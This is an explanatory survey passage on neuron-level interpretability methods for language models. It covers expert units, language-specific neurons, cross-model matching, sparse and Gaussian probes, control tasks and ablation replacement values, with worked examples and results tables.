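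In the image network, Mu and Andreas counted only the highest 0.5% of a neuron's activations as active. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the resulting formulas describe only a small part of the neuron's behaviour, and they search for formulas for several activation ranges. In the language network, Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero as active, so the formulas cover all active values but treat weak and strong ones alike.

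### Average precision and expert units

Average precision needs no threshold. The researcher sorts the sentences by the neuron's value, from highest to lowest. At each sentence that contains the concept, the researcher calculates the share of sentences so far that contain it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the concept occurs in the first, second and fourth of five sentences, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. A neuron scores 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it.

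In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) used this score to look for "expert units" in ten pre-trained transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2. Their units are the individual outputs of the four linear layers in each transformer block, two in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part. A unit's value for a sentence is its highest activation on any token, so a single word can produce a high value even if the unit is inactive on the rest of the sentence.

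The researchers tested 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and a number in a similar range that did not. In the large version of RoBERTa, the median "sense" concept, such as "chair" meaning a seat, had 7 units out of 221,184 with an average precision of at least 0.95. The units in the first, expanding layer of the feed-forward block did best. In GPT-2 large, that layer captured about 3.5 times as many concepts as the corresponding attention layer.

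The comparison sentences affect what these scores mean. For a sense concept, the comparison sentences did not contain the keyword, so a unit that responded to the word "chair" in any meaning could score almost perfectly. For the 297 "homograph" concepts, both sets of sentences contained the keyword, but with different meanings, such as a chair to sit on and a professor's chair. Scores for these concepts varied widely, and the models had no good expert for many of them. Many sense experts may therefore detect words more than meanings. Suau and colleagues suggest that homographs may require sets of units.

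Another way to control for wording is to compare nearly identical sentences. In 2025, *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* described a score based on pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence. The score uses only a neuron's activation at the last token and measures how reliably the neuron separates the two sentences in each pair. In the large language model Qwen3, average scores for syntax and word forms peaked in early layers, and those for conceptual understanding in middle to late layers.

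Suau and colleagues also found that models with more expert units did better on standard language tasks, with an average squared correlation of 0.833. This figure is based on at most five models per task, and the researchers chose the cut-off for an expert to maximize the correlation, although it stayed almost the same when they used different subsets of the tasks.

To test whether GPT-2 large uses its expert units, they clamped the top units for a concept to their median values on inputs containing that concept. In one test, the prompt was "Once upon a time" and the concept was "bird". With 40 units clamped, the sample text did not mention birds. With 60 it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200 of the model's 414,720 units it became repetitions of "bird". In another test, clamping the units for one meaning of "lead" produced text about a race, and clamping those for another meaning produced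 text about metals. These samples show that the units can affect what the model writes, but they don't show how often the method succeeds.

### Neurons for particular languages

Languages are easier to score than word senses because every token in a text can carry evidence of its language. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) adapted average precision by using each neuron's mean activation over all the tokens of a text instead of its maximum. They used 500 texts in each of six languages and eight generative transformers with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. A very low score means that the neuron's activation is lower in the target language than in the others.

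The selected neurons were mostly in the first and last few layers. In the smallest XGLM model, any two languages shared less than 5% of them. Kojima and colleagues then clamped all 2,000 neurons to their median values for the target language and generated text without a prompt. The share of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages, rose from 9.3% to 88.3% in the 564-million-parameter XGLM and from 14.5% to 35.7% in Llama 2 7B. Clamping only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama 2 7B raised the share to only 15.3%, so the lowest-scoring neurons contributed a great deal to the increase.

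When a prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, clamping the German neurons raised the share of German output from 0% to 66%. When the prompt asked for Japanese, clamping the German neurons produced German only 2% of the time, although clamping the Chinese neurons still produced Chinese 96% of the time. When the prompt asked for German, clamping the German neurons made the translation worse. Clamping can therefore determine the output language when the prompt doesn't specify one, but it usually doesn't override an explicit instruction.

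Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count how often a neuron is active and ignore how strongly. Their score is called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each language $k$, $p_k$ is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. The researchers divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad \text{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k$$

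The entropy is low when most of a neuron's activity is in a few languages. A neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 10% of French tokens and 10% of Spanish tokens has normalized shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which give an entropy of 0.74. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. If the first neuron were active on only 6%, 1% and 1% of tokens, its entropy would still be 0.74, so Tang and colleagues also require a minimum level of activity in at least one language.

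A neuron can have a low score even if it responds to more than one language. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens, 60% of Spanish tokens and no Chinese tokens scores 0.69, lower than the mostly Chinese neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes the same point about neurons that several languages share.

Tang and colleagues estimated the shares from 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They studied Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and BLOOM with 7.1 billion, and repeated the test on other models, including Mistral and OPT. They considered only the output of the activation function in the feed-forward block, which in Llama is the value before multiplication by the second projection. They counted about 352,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B, while Kojima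 and colleagues, who also included other components, counted 1.36 million.

To test the selection, Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language to zero. This made the models worse at predicting text mainly in that language. They also asked GPT-4 to rate answers by Llama 2 70B from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
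| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing a language's own neurons lowered its rating the most, and removing random neurons made little difference. But removing the French neurons lowered the Spanish rating almost as much as removing the Spanish ones, and vice versa. "Language-specific" is therefore too strong a description for these two sets. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share.

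Some of the neurons may thus respond to a writing system rather than a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applied LAPE to neurons and sparse autoencoder features and, as its title indicates, concludes that the models encode script more than linguistic structure.

Tang and colleagues also raised the activations of a given language's neurons to their average for that language. Llama 2 70B then answered questions in the right language more often, with the rate for Indonesian rising from 40% to 99%. Controlling the output language is different from transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to a task in another, and which Tang and colleagues left to future work. Testing transfer would require changing the neurons and then measuring accuracy on a task, because a wrong answer in fluent Indonesian would still count as a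 success in a test of output language.

Later studies adopted LAPE with different cut-offs. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects between 1% and 5% of neurons, and *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) lets the user set the percentage. The number of neurons identified as language-specific therefore depends partly on the cut-off the analyst chooses.

### Matching neurons across models

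All of these scores require a labelled concept. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked neurons without labels. They hypothesized that separately trained models learn similar properties, so a neuron with a close match in another model is likely to be important.

They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three simply reproduced the English. The neurons are the 500 units in the top layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. Bau and colleagues correlated the activations of units in different models word by word over the same text, so every word counts equally and frequent words have the most influence. They compared four rankings:

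- Maximum correlation uses a unit's single best match in any other model.
- Minimum correlation finds the best match in each other model and uses the weakest of these.
- Regression ranking measures how well a weighted sum of all the units in another model predicts the unit.
- SVCCA, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, ranks directions that two models have in common. Each direction can combine many units.

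Suppose one unit's best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and another unit's have 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first unit ranks higher by maximum correlation (0.9 against 0.7), but the second ranks higher by minimum correlation (0.6 against 0.3).

In an English–Spanish translation model, zeroing the top 50 units in any of the three rankings lowered BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with reference translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. Units with close matches in other models are therefore more important to this model as a group, although the test does not show what each unit does.

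Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translations. They chose the units for this in a different way, with a simple statistical model that predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word from each unit's activation, and so they did need labels. For a word they wanted to change, they set the unit to

$$\alpha=\mu_1+\beta(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is its mean activation for one value of the property, $\mu_2$ is its mean for the other, and $\beta$ controls how far the new value overshoots. Changing one unit turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases, and the present into the past in 49%. For number and gender, the best results were 37% and 21%, with five units each, and changing more units did not help. These rates describe many words in one corpus, so they are global evidence that the model uses the units. They also show how much success depends on the property.

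Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied cross-model matching to GPT-2's MLP neurons. They used five versions each of the small and medium models, which started from different random weights. For every neuron in one model, they looked for the most highly correlated neuron in each of the others, measured across 100 million tokens of varied text.

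With tens of thousands of candidates, even a meaningless neuron will have some match. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after mixing the activations in each layer of the other models with a random matrix, which destroys the privileged basis. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two best matches over the set $M$ of other models:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

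Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture. If the best matches average 0.8 and the best mixtures 0.2, the excess is 0.6. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and noted that this threshold has no principled basis. In the medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 4.16% in the small model and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Pythia-160M is closer in size to the small GPT-2 than to the medium one, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

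Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation, and Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families. Each test measured how well a property of the text explained the variation in a neuron's activation. Neurons in the most common family respond to a single word or word piece. This family includes neurons for individual letters, covering 18 of the 26 in the English alphabet. Other families respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals and negation, or topics such as places in Canada. The researchers also describe a few "entropy neurons", which change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

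Because few neurons are universal, a description of one neuron in one GPT-2 model usually cannot be transferred to a single neuron in another, even if both models have the same architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of a network's behaviour. But a neuron can be important in its own model without having a counterpart in another. Arora and colleagues, for example, found their verb-agreement neurons without looking for such counterparts.

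### Information spread over several neurons

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss information that only a combination of neurons carries. Suppose neuron A has the values 1, 5 and 9 on three sentences with a concept, and neuron B has 0, 4 and 8. On three sentences without the concept, A has 0, 4 and 8, and B has 1, 5 and 9. The average precision is 0.76 for A and 0.5 for B, so neither looks like an expert. Yet A minus B is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent. Mu and Andreas acknowledge this limit of neuron-level explanations. Longer formulas do not remove it, because they combine concepts but still describe only one neuron.

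The four rankings by Bau and colleagues show the effect in a real network. Maximum and minimum correlation, which compare single units, gave high ranks to units that track a word's position in the sentence. Regression and SVCCA, which can draw on many units of the other model, more often gave high ranks to information about the current word's identity. Bau and colleagues conclude that a few units can represent position, while information about the word is often distributed. They suggest that number and gender are also more distributed than tense, which would explain why those two were harder to control.

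Single-neuron scores can also make a group look more informative than it is. Two neurons that respond to the same word both score highly, even though the second adds little information. Gurnee and colleagues found many apparent duplicates among the universal neurons, including 105 for the marker at the start of a text. Few of these had nearly identical weights, so some may respond differently to rarer features. The ten highest-scoring neurons may therefore carry ten separate pieces of information or ten noisy copies of one, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

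## Selecting neurons with trained classifiers

Neurons A and B looked unhelpful when scored individually, although the difference between their activations identified the concept perfectly. A classifier that receives both activations can compute this difference by giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Without changing the network, they record its activations on labelled text, train the probe to predict the labels, and rank the neurons by how much each contributes to the probe's predictions.

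Like the single-neuron scores, the ranking applies to the labelled texts as a whole, but it also depends on choices unrelated to the network, such as the type of probe and the penalty on its weights.

### From weights to a ranking

Most probes use logistic regression. If $z$ is the list of activations for a word and $\theta_l$ is the list of weights for label $l$, such as "noun", the probe calculates a score $\theta_l\cdot z$ for every label and converts the scores into probabilities:

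$$P_\theta(l\mid z)=\frac{\exp(\theta_l\cdot z)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\theta_{l'}\cdot z)}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimize

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_i\log P_\theta(l_i\mid z_i)+\lambda_1\sum_j|\theta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The second and third terms are the L1 and L2 penalties, which discourage large weights. The researcher sets their strengths, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

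Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and their weights must add up to 2 for the probe to fit the labels. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) give identical predictions. The L2 penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for the first pair and 2² + 0² = 4 for the second, so it favours (1, 1). The L1 penalty is 2 for both pairs, so training could end at either one or somewhere in between. Under L1, the two neurons could therefore tie, or one could rank near the top and the other at the bottom, with the same data and accuracy.

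Exact copies are rare, and when two neurons differ slightly, the L1 penalty depends on which one the classifier uses. If the second neuron's activation is always 0.9 times the first's, the L1 penalty is 2 for using the first neuron alone and 2/0.9 = 2.22 for using the second alone. L1 therefore gives the second neuron a weight of zero, whereas L2 gives the two neurons weights of about 1.10 and 0.99. L1 is better for finding a short list of neurons, and L2 for finding every neuron that carries the concept. The elastic net, which combines the two penalties, keeps lists fairly short without dropping near-duplicates arbitrarily.

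Researchers rank the neurons by absolute weight, since a strongly negative weight is also informative. A neuron whose activations are ten times smaller than another's needs a weight ten times larger to have the same influence, so Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling every neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training the probe.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used an L1 probe to find an LSTM unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their tests. It had one layer of 4,096 units and read text byte by byte, which for English mostly means character by character. They trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, with next-byte prediction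 as its only task and no sentiment labels. (Sajjad and colleagues date the sentiment probe to 2019, the year of Radford's report on GPT-2.)

They then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained probes on the final cell state, after applying tanh to keep each value between −1 and 1. They chose the L1 penalty because it worked better with few labelled examples. When they inspected how much each unit contributed to the probes, one unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two distinct groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe using all 4,096 units.

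The comparison shows only that the other 4,095 units add little once the probe has the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues infer that this unit holds almost all the information the model keeps about sentiment, but some of the other units could hold copies of the same information, like the second neuron in the example above.

To test whether the network uses the unit, they clamped it to 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. One sample generated with the unit at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one generated with it at −1 ended "Very disappointed." Some of the negative samples also contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The few published samples show that the unit can influence the output, but without a success rate we can't tell how reliably it does so.

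The network did less well on text unlike its training data. On sentences from film reviews, a probe using all the units reached 91.8%, above the previous best of 90.2%. On Yelp reviews of businesses it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier based on common word sequences. Its accuracy on Yelp rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest that a model trained on product reviews has learned little about hospitality or location. The network also did poorly at judging how similar two image captions are in meaning. These tests used the whole cell state, so they don't show how well the sentiment unit alone transfers to other text.

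### Grammatical categories in LSTMs

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues applied elastic-net probes to many concepts at once. They studied LSTM translation models for English, French and German, and LSTM language models trained on the same text. The neurons were dimensions of the hidden states, taken from the encoder in the translation models. The labels were parts of speech, finer word-form categories and semantic categories such as "location".

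For each label, the researchers took the neurons with the largest absolute weights until these made up a chosen share of the total absolute weight. With weights of 5, −3, 1 and 1, for instance, the first neuron makes up 50% of the total and the first two make up 80%. To make one ranking for all labels, they raised the share step by step and added each label's new neurons to a common list.

They checked the ranking by keeping only the top or bottom neurons, first with the original probe and then with a newly trained one. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech in a translation model:

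| Neurons kept | Original probe, other neurons set to zero | Probe retrained on these neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The second column of results shows that the bottom neurons still carry a good deal of information about parts of speech, although the first column suggests that they are almost useless. The original probe relied little on them because better neurons were available. A low weight therefore means that a neuron adds little to the others, but it can still encode relevant information.

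Dalvi and colleagues compared categories by counting the neurons that covered 25% of each label's total weight. Closed-class categories, which rarely gain new words, required few neurons: only a couple for months of the year and fewer than ten for the end of a sentence. Open-class categories such as nouns, verbs and adjectives required several dozen. This pattern makes sense, since a category with thousands of members has more varied activations. But the exact counts depend on the 25% cut-off and the penalties, and the L2 penalty increases them by spreading weight across similar neurons.

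Some of the top neurons had recognizable roles. One in the English–French model had strongly positive values on third-person present-tense verbs and strongly negative ones on past-tense verbs. Another responded to months, although the ten words that activated it most strongly included "presidential" as well as "August" and "July".

Accuracy alone is weak evidence of how much grammar the network has learned, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. For English, guessing each word's most frequent tag is 91.6% accurate, 1.9 percentage points below the probe with all neurons. The probe beat this baseline in ten of twelve combinations of model, language and labels, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. Dalvi and colleagues mention only one exception, French parts of speech in the language model, but in their results the French translation model also scored below the baseline on word-form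 categories.

### Choosing dimensions with a Gaussian probe

A researcher can measure how well a probe predicts the concept from a small set of neurons alone, instead of reading the probe's weights. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) did this for properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They compared fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, with the last layer of a multilingual BERT. A neuron here is a dimension of the fastText vector or of that BERT layer's output.

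Comparing sets of neurons normally takes too long. A greedy search, which picks the best single dimension and then keeps adding the one that helps most, would have to train about 38,400 probes to choose 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions for one property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe that they train only once. For every value $v$ of a property, such as "past", it fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ to the word vectors. For a set $C$ of dimensions, the probability of $v$ is then

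$$p(v\mid h_C)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(h_C\mid\mu_{v,C},\Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal N(h_C\mid\mu_{v',C},\Sigma_{v',C})}$$

To get the probe for three dimensions, the researcher keeps three entries of each mean and the matching rows and columns of each covariance matrix, without retraining. The greedy search can still miss the best set, because it never drops a dimension it has chosen.

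The Gaussian probe can also use patterns that a linear probe cannot. Suppose a neuron stays near 0 on past-tense verbs and is near either −3 or 3 on present-tense verbs. Its mean is about the same for both tenses, so a linear probe gains almost nothing from it. The Gaussian probe can separate the tenses because the neuron's values vary much more on present-tense verbs.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured success mainly by mutual information, since accuracy can mislead. For Latin, their probe was right slightly over 65% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the most common value. They estimated a lower bound on the information from the probe's predictions on $N$ test words:

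$$\text{MI}\ \ge\ H(V)+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2 p(v_n\mid h_n)$$

$H(V)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations. For tense, it is 1 bit if past and present are equally common. A probe that gives the correct tense a probability of 0.9 on every word leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the chosen dimensions carry at least 0.85 bits of information about tense. Dividing this information by $H(V)$ gives a score with a maximum of 1.

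Two fastText dimensions scored 0.306 on average, about twice as much as two BERT dimensions, but with 50 dimensions the gap shrank to 0.053. About 10 dimensions were enough for a property in fastText and about 35 in BERT, and adding more helped little. Sajjad and colleagues report that two were enough in fastText, but in the original study two dimensions only sometimes gave half as much information as 50.

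Neither fastText vectors nor BERT's layer outputs have a privileged basis, so rotating the axes could change the number of dimensions needed without losing any information. The activations don't always follow a Gaussian distribution, so the probe can underestimate how much information a set of dimensions contains. Its estimates fell as the search added more dimensions, so the researchers reported the best score from any smaller set within the chosen one.

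*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms that the Gaussian probe works better on small sets of dimensions than on large ones. The paper introduces a probe that treats the choice of dimensions as an unknown during training. The main version of this probe beat the Gaussian probe half the time on random sets of 10 BERT dimensions and 99% of the time on sets of 250.

### Sparse probes in larger transformers

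A k-sparse probe limits the number of neurons directly by allowing at most $k$ nonzero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes on MLP neurons in seven Pythia models, generative transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features of text, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people.

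Trying every set of $k$ neurons is impractical even for small $k$, because a layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose mean activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. They then trained a probe on these neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. For small $k$, they also used an algorithm that finds the provably best set among the neurons that passed the first filter.

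They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The two can suggest how to correct a neuron's label. High recall with low precision means that the neuron responds to the feature and to other things. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron responds to a narrower feature, such as French nouns instead of French in general.

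In early layers, many single neurons distinguished a compound such as "social security" almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the unrelated phrases mostly differed from neuron to neuron. This is direct evidence of superposition in a language model. Statistics of the weights suggest that superposition is most common in the first quarter of the layers.

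Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to represent the context of a whole passage. One was active on French text, and another was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, where one neuron is a much smaller part of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have proved that such neurons have a single meaning, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

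Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied:

- Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from single neurons as models grew.
- Parts of speech and compound words changed little with size.
- Some simple features, such as words in capitals, needed fewer neurons in the smallest models. Larger models may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

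Some features had no sparse representation. The probe needed about 1,024 neurons to recognize false statements with 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it was detecting an unexpected ending more than falsehood.

The fact that a probe needs several neurons does not prove superposition either. If a model has one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "soccer player", a probe for living female soccer players needs all three, even though each neuron has a clear meaning.

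A neuron can have an excellent F1 score for a label that describes it poorly. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but in ordinary documents less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. This problem is easy to miss when the feature is rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of title words and 1% of other words. In a test set of 100 title words and 300 other words, it is active on 95 title words and 3 others, so its precision is 97%. In running text with 100 title words per 100,000, it is active on 95 title words and about 1,000 others, so its precision is about 9%.

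For factual knowledge, newer work favours sparse autoencoder features over neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared the two on 1,000 sampled facts and found the features more interpretable. In the 2026 study of verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, MLP neurons matched such features. These results are compatible because the first study measured how easily people can interpret a unit, while the second measured how few units reproduce a behaviour.

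### Memorization and control tasks

A probe can succeed without detecting the intended concept. If its training data always label "dog" as a noun, it can learn to recognize the word "dog" from the activations and memorize its label. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this kind of memorization. A control task gives every word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be in category 7. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label.

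A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This is unrelated to the selectivity score that Na and colleagues used for units.) A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 25 points. If it scored 93% on the random labels, its 95% on the real task would be weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. Sajjad and colleagues report that Durrani and colleagues adapted control tasks to neuron probes in 2020.

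A probe with one neuron learns only a weight and a threshold, so it can't memorize the labels of thousands of words. But a search over many neurons can find one that matches the labels by chance. Suppose every neuron in the largest Pythia model turned on or off at random, independently of the others, for each of 20 sentences. Each neuron would have about a one in a million chance of matching a given set of labels. With 524,288 neurons, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 39%. Researchers therefore have to test the chosen neuron on new sentences. Antverg and Belinkov separately objected in 2021 that a good classifier can hide a poor ranking of neurons.

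### Encoding without use

Passing these checks shows that the neurons encode the concept, but not that the network uses them, because the probe is a separate classifier whose weights play no part in the network's output. For example, a translation model could keep information about a word's tense in a neuron that no later layer uses. A probe would find that neuron as easily as one that determines the tense of the translation.

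Dalvi and colleagues found that the probes' top neurons mattered less to translation than the top neurons in the ranking made without labels, which was based on matches with neurons in other models. Removing the probes' top neurons from the English–French model still did more harm than removing the neurons with the weakest matches.

The result was more negative for facts about people in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that predicted a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person was alive. When they removed individual neurons and asked the model for these facts, its answers hardly changed. The model may have computed the fact before the neuron responded to it, or other neurons may have carried the same information.

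## Removing words or neurons and measuring the change

Ablation can show whether a network uses the neurons that a probe selects. But "feature ablation" can mean either disabling a unit inside the network or deleting a word from the input and leaving the network unchanged. Suppose a classifier rates "not good" as negative. If deleting "not" makes the rating positive, the prediction depends on that word, but the test doesn't show which units processed it. If disabling a unit has the same effect, the prediction depends on that unit, but we still don't know which words the unit responds to.

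### One formula for words and units

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored both operations with one formula. Let $S(e,c)=-\log P(c)$ be the network's loss on an example $e$ with the correct label $c$, and let $S(e,c,\neg d)$ be its loss after the researcher erases $d$. Here $d$ can be an input word, a dimension of a word vector or a hidden unit. Erasing a dimension or unit means setting it to 0. The importance of $d$ is the average relative increase in loss over a set $E$ of examples:

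$$I(d)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{S(e,c,\neg d)-S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but this version matches the paper's results, where harmful removals have positive scores. The score is a local finding if $E$ contains a single sentence and a global one if $E$ is a whole test set.

Because the formula divides by the original loss, it gives high scores when the network was confident to begin with. If erasing a unit lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is 9.5. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is only 2.3, although the probability falls much further.

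Li and colleagues first erased dimensions of word vectors in small feed-forward networks that labelled words, for instance by part of speech. With GloVe vectors, a standard set of word embeddings, dimension 31 had by far the highest importance score on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, accuracy did not fall. Both dimensions correlated with word frequency, which the network could evidently use but did not need. In the hidden layers, importance was spread more evenly over the units.

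Li and colleagues also erased words from film reviews. In a bidirectional LSTM, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104. Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. The sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" has a very positive label, and erasing "bonehead" reduced the loss by 82%. They used such cases to find out what confuses the network.

### Choosing a replacement value

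A network can't run with a missing neuron, so the researcher has to replace the neuron's activation with another value. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5.0 and is 5.2 on a given input, and the output adds the activation with a weight of 1.

| Replacement | New value | Reported change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.2 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Resampled from another input | 4.6, for example | 0.6 |

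Zero ablation measures the neuron's whole contribution, including the 5.0 it adds on a typical input, whereas mean ablation measures only how its contribution on this input differs from the average. A neuron whose value is always 5.0 would therefore look important under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. With resampling, the result depends on which other input supplies the replacement value. In this linear example, the average over many replacement inputs is again 0.2, but in a real network, later nonlinear layers can make that average differ from the result of mean ablation.

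The replacement can also be a value that the neuron never has in normal use. If a neuron always stays between 4 and 6, the later layers never received a zero from it in training, and their response to a zero may be unrelated to the information the neuron carries. The mean can have the same problem. A neuron that is 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. A resampled value occurs in normal use, but it may contradict the values of the other neurons, which still come from the original input.

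Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two causes of the damage. Deletion removes information about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or responds in a way it never did in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's value with the constant that does the least harm:

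$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_X\,\mathcal L\big(M(X;a),\,M(X)\big)$$

$M(X;a)$ is the output on input $X$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far this output is from the normal output $M(X)$. Like $a$, zero, mean and resampled values chosen independently of the input carry no information about it, so using them removes just as much information. Any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

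Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By this measure, most of the damage measured by the usual methods is due to spoofing. Li and Janson tested attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the shares for single neurons could differ. Optimal ablation also requires a separate optimization for every component and task.

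Another 2024 study does compare replacement values on neurons, though not on MLP neurons. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, used the entries of the attention heads' output before its final projection. They proposed peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. For the neuron that is usually at 0 and sometimes at 10, this would be 0. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% and measured how often the model predicted the right token. With half of the neurons ablated, the accuracies were:

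| Replacement | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 60.1% | 55.1% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 44.5% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 42.4% | 51.1% |
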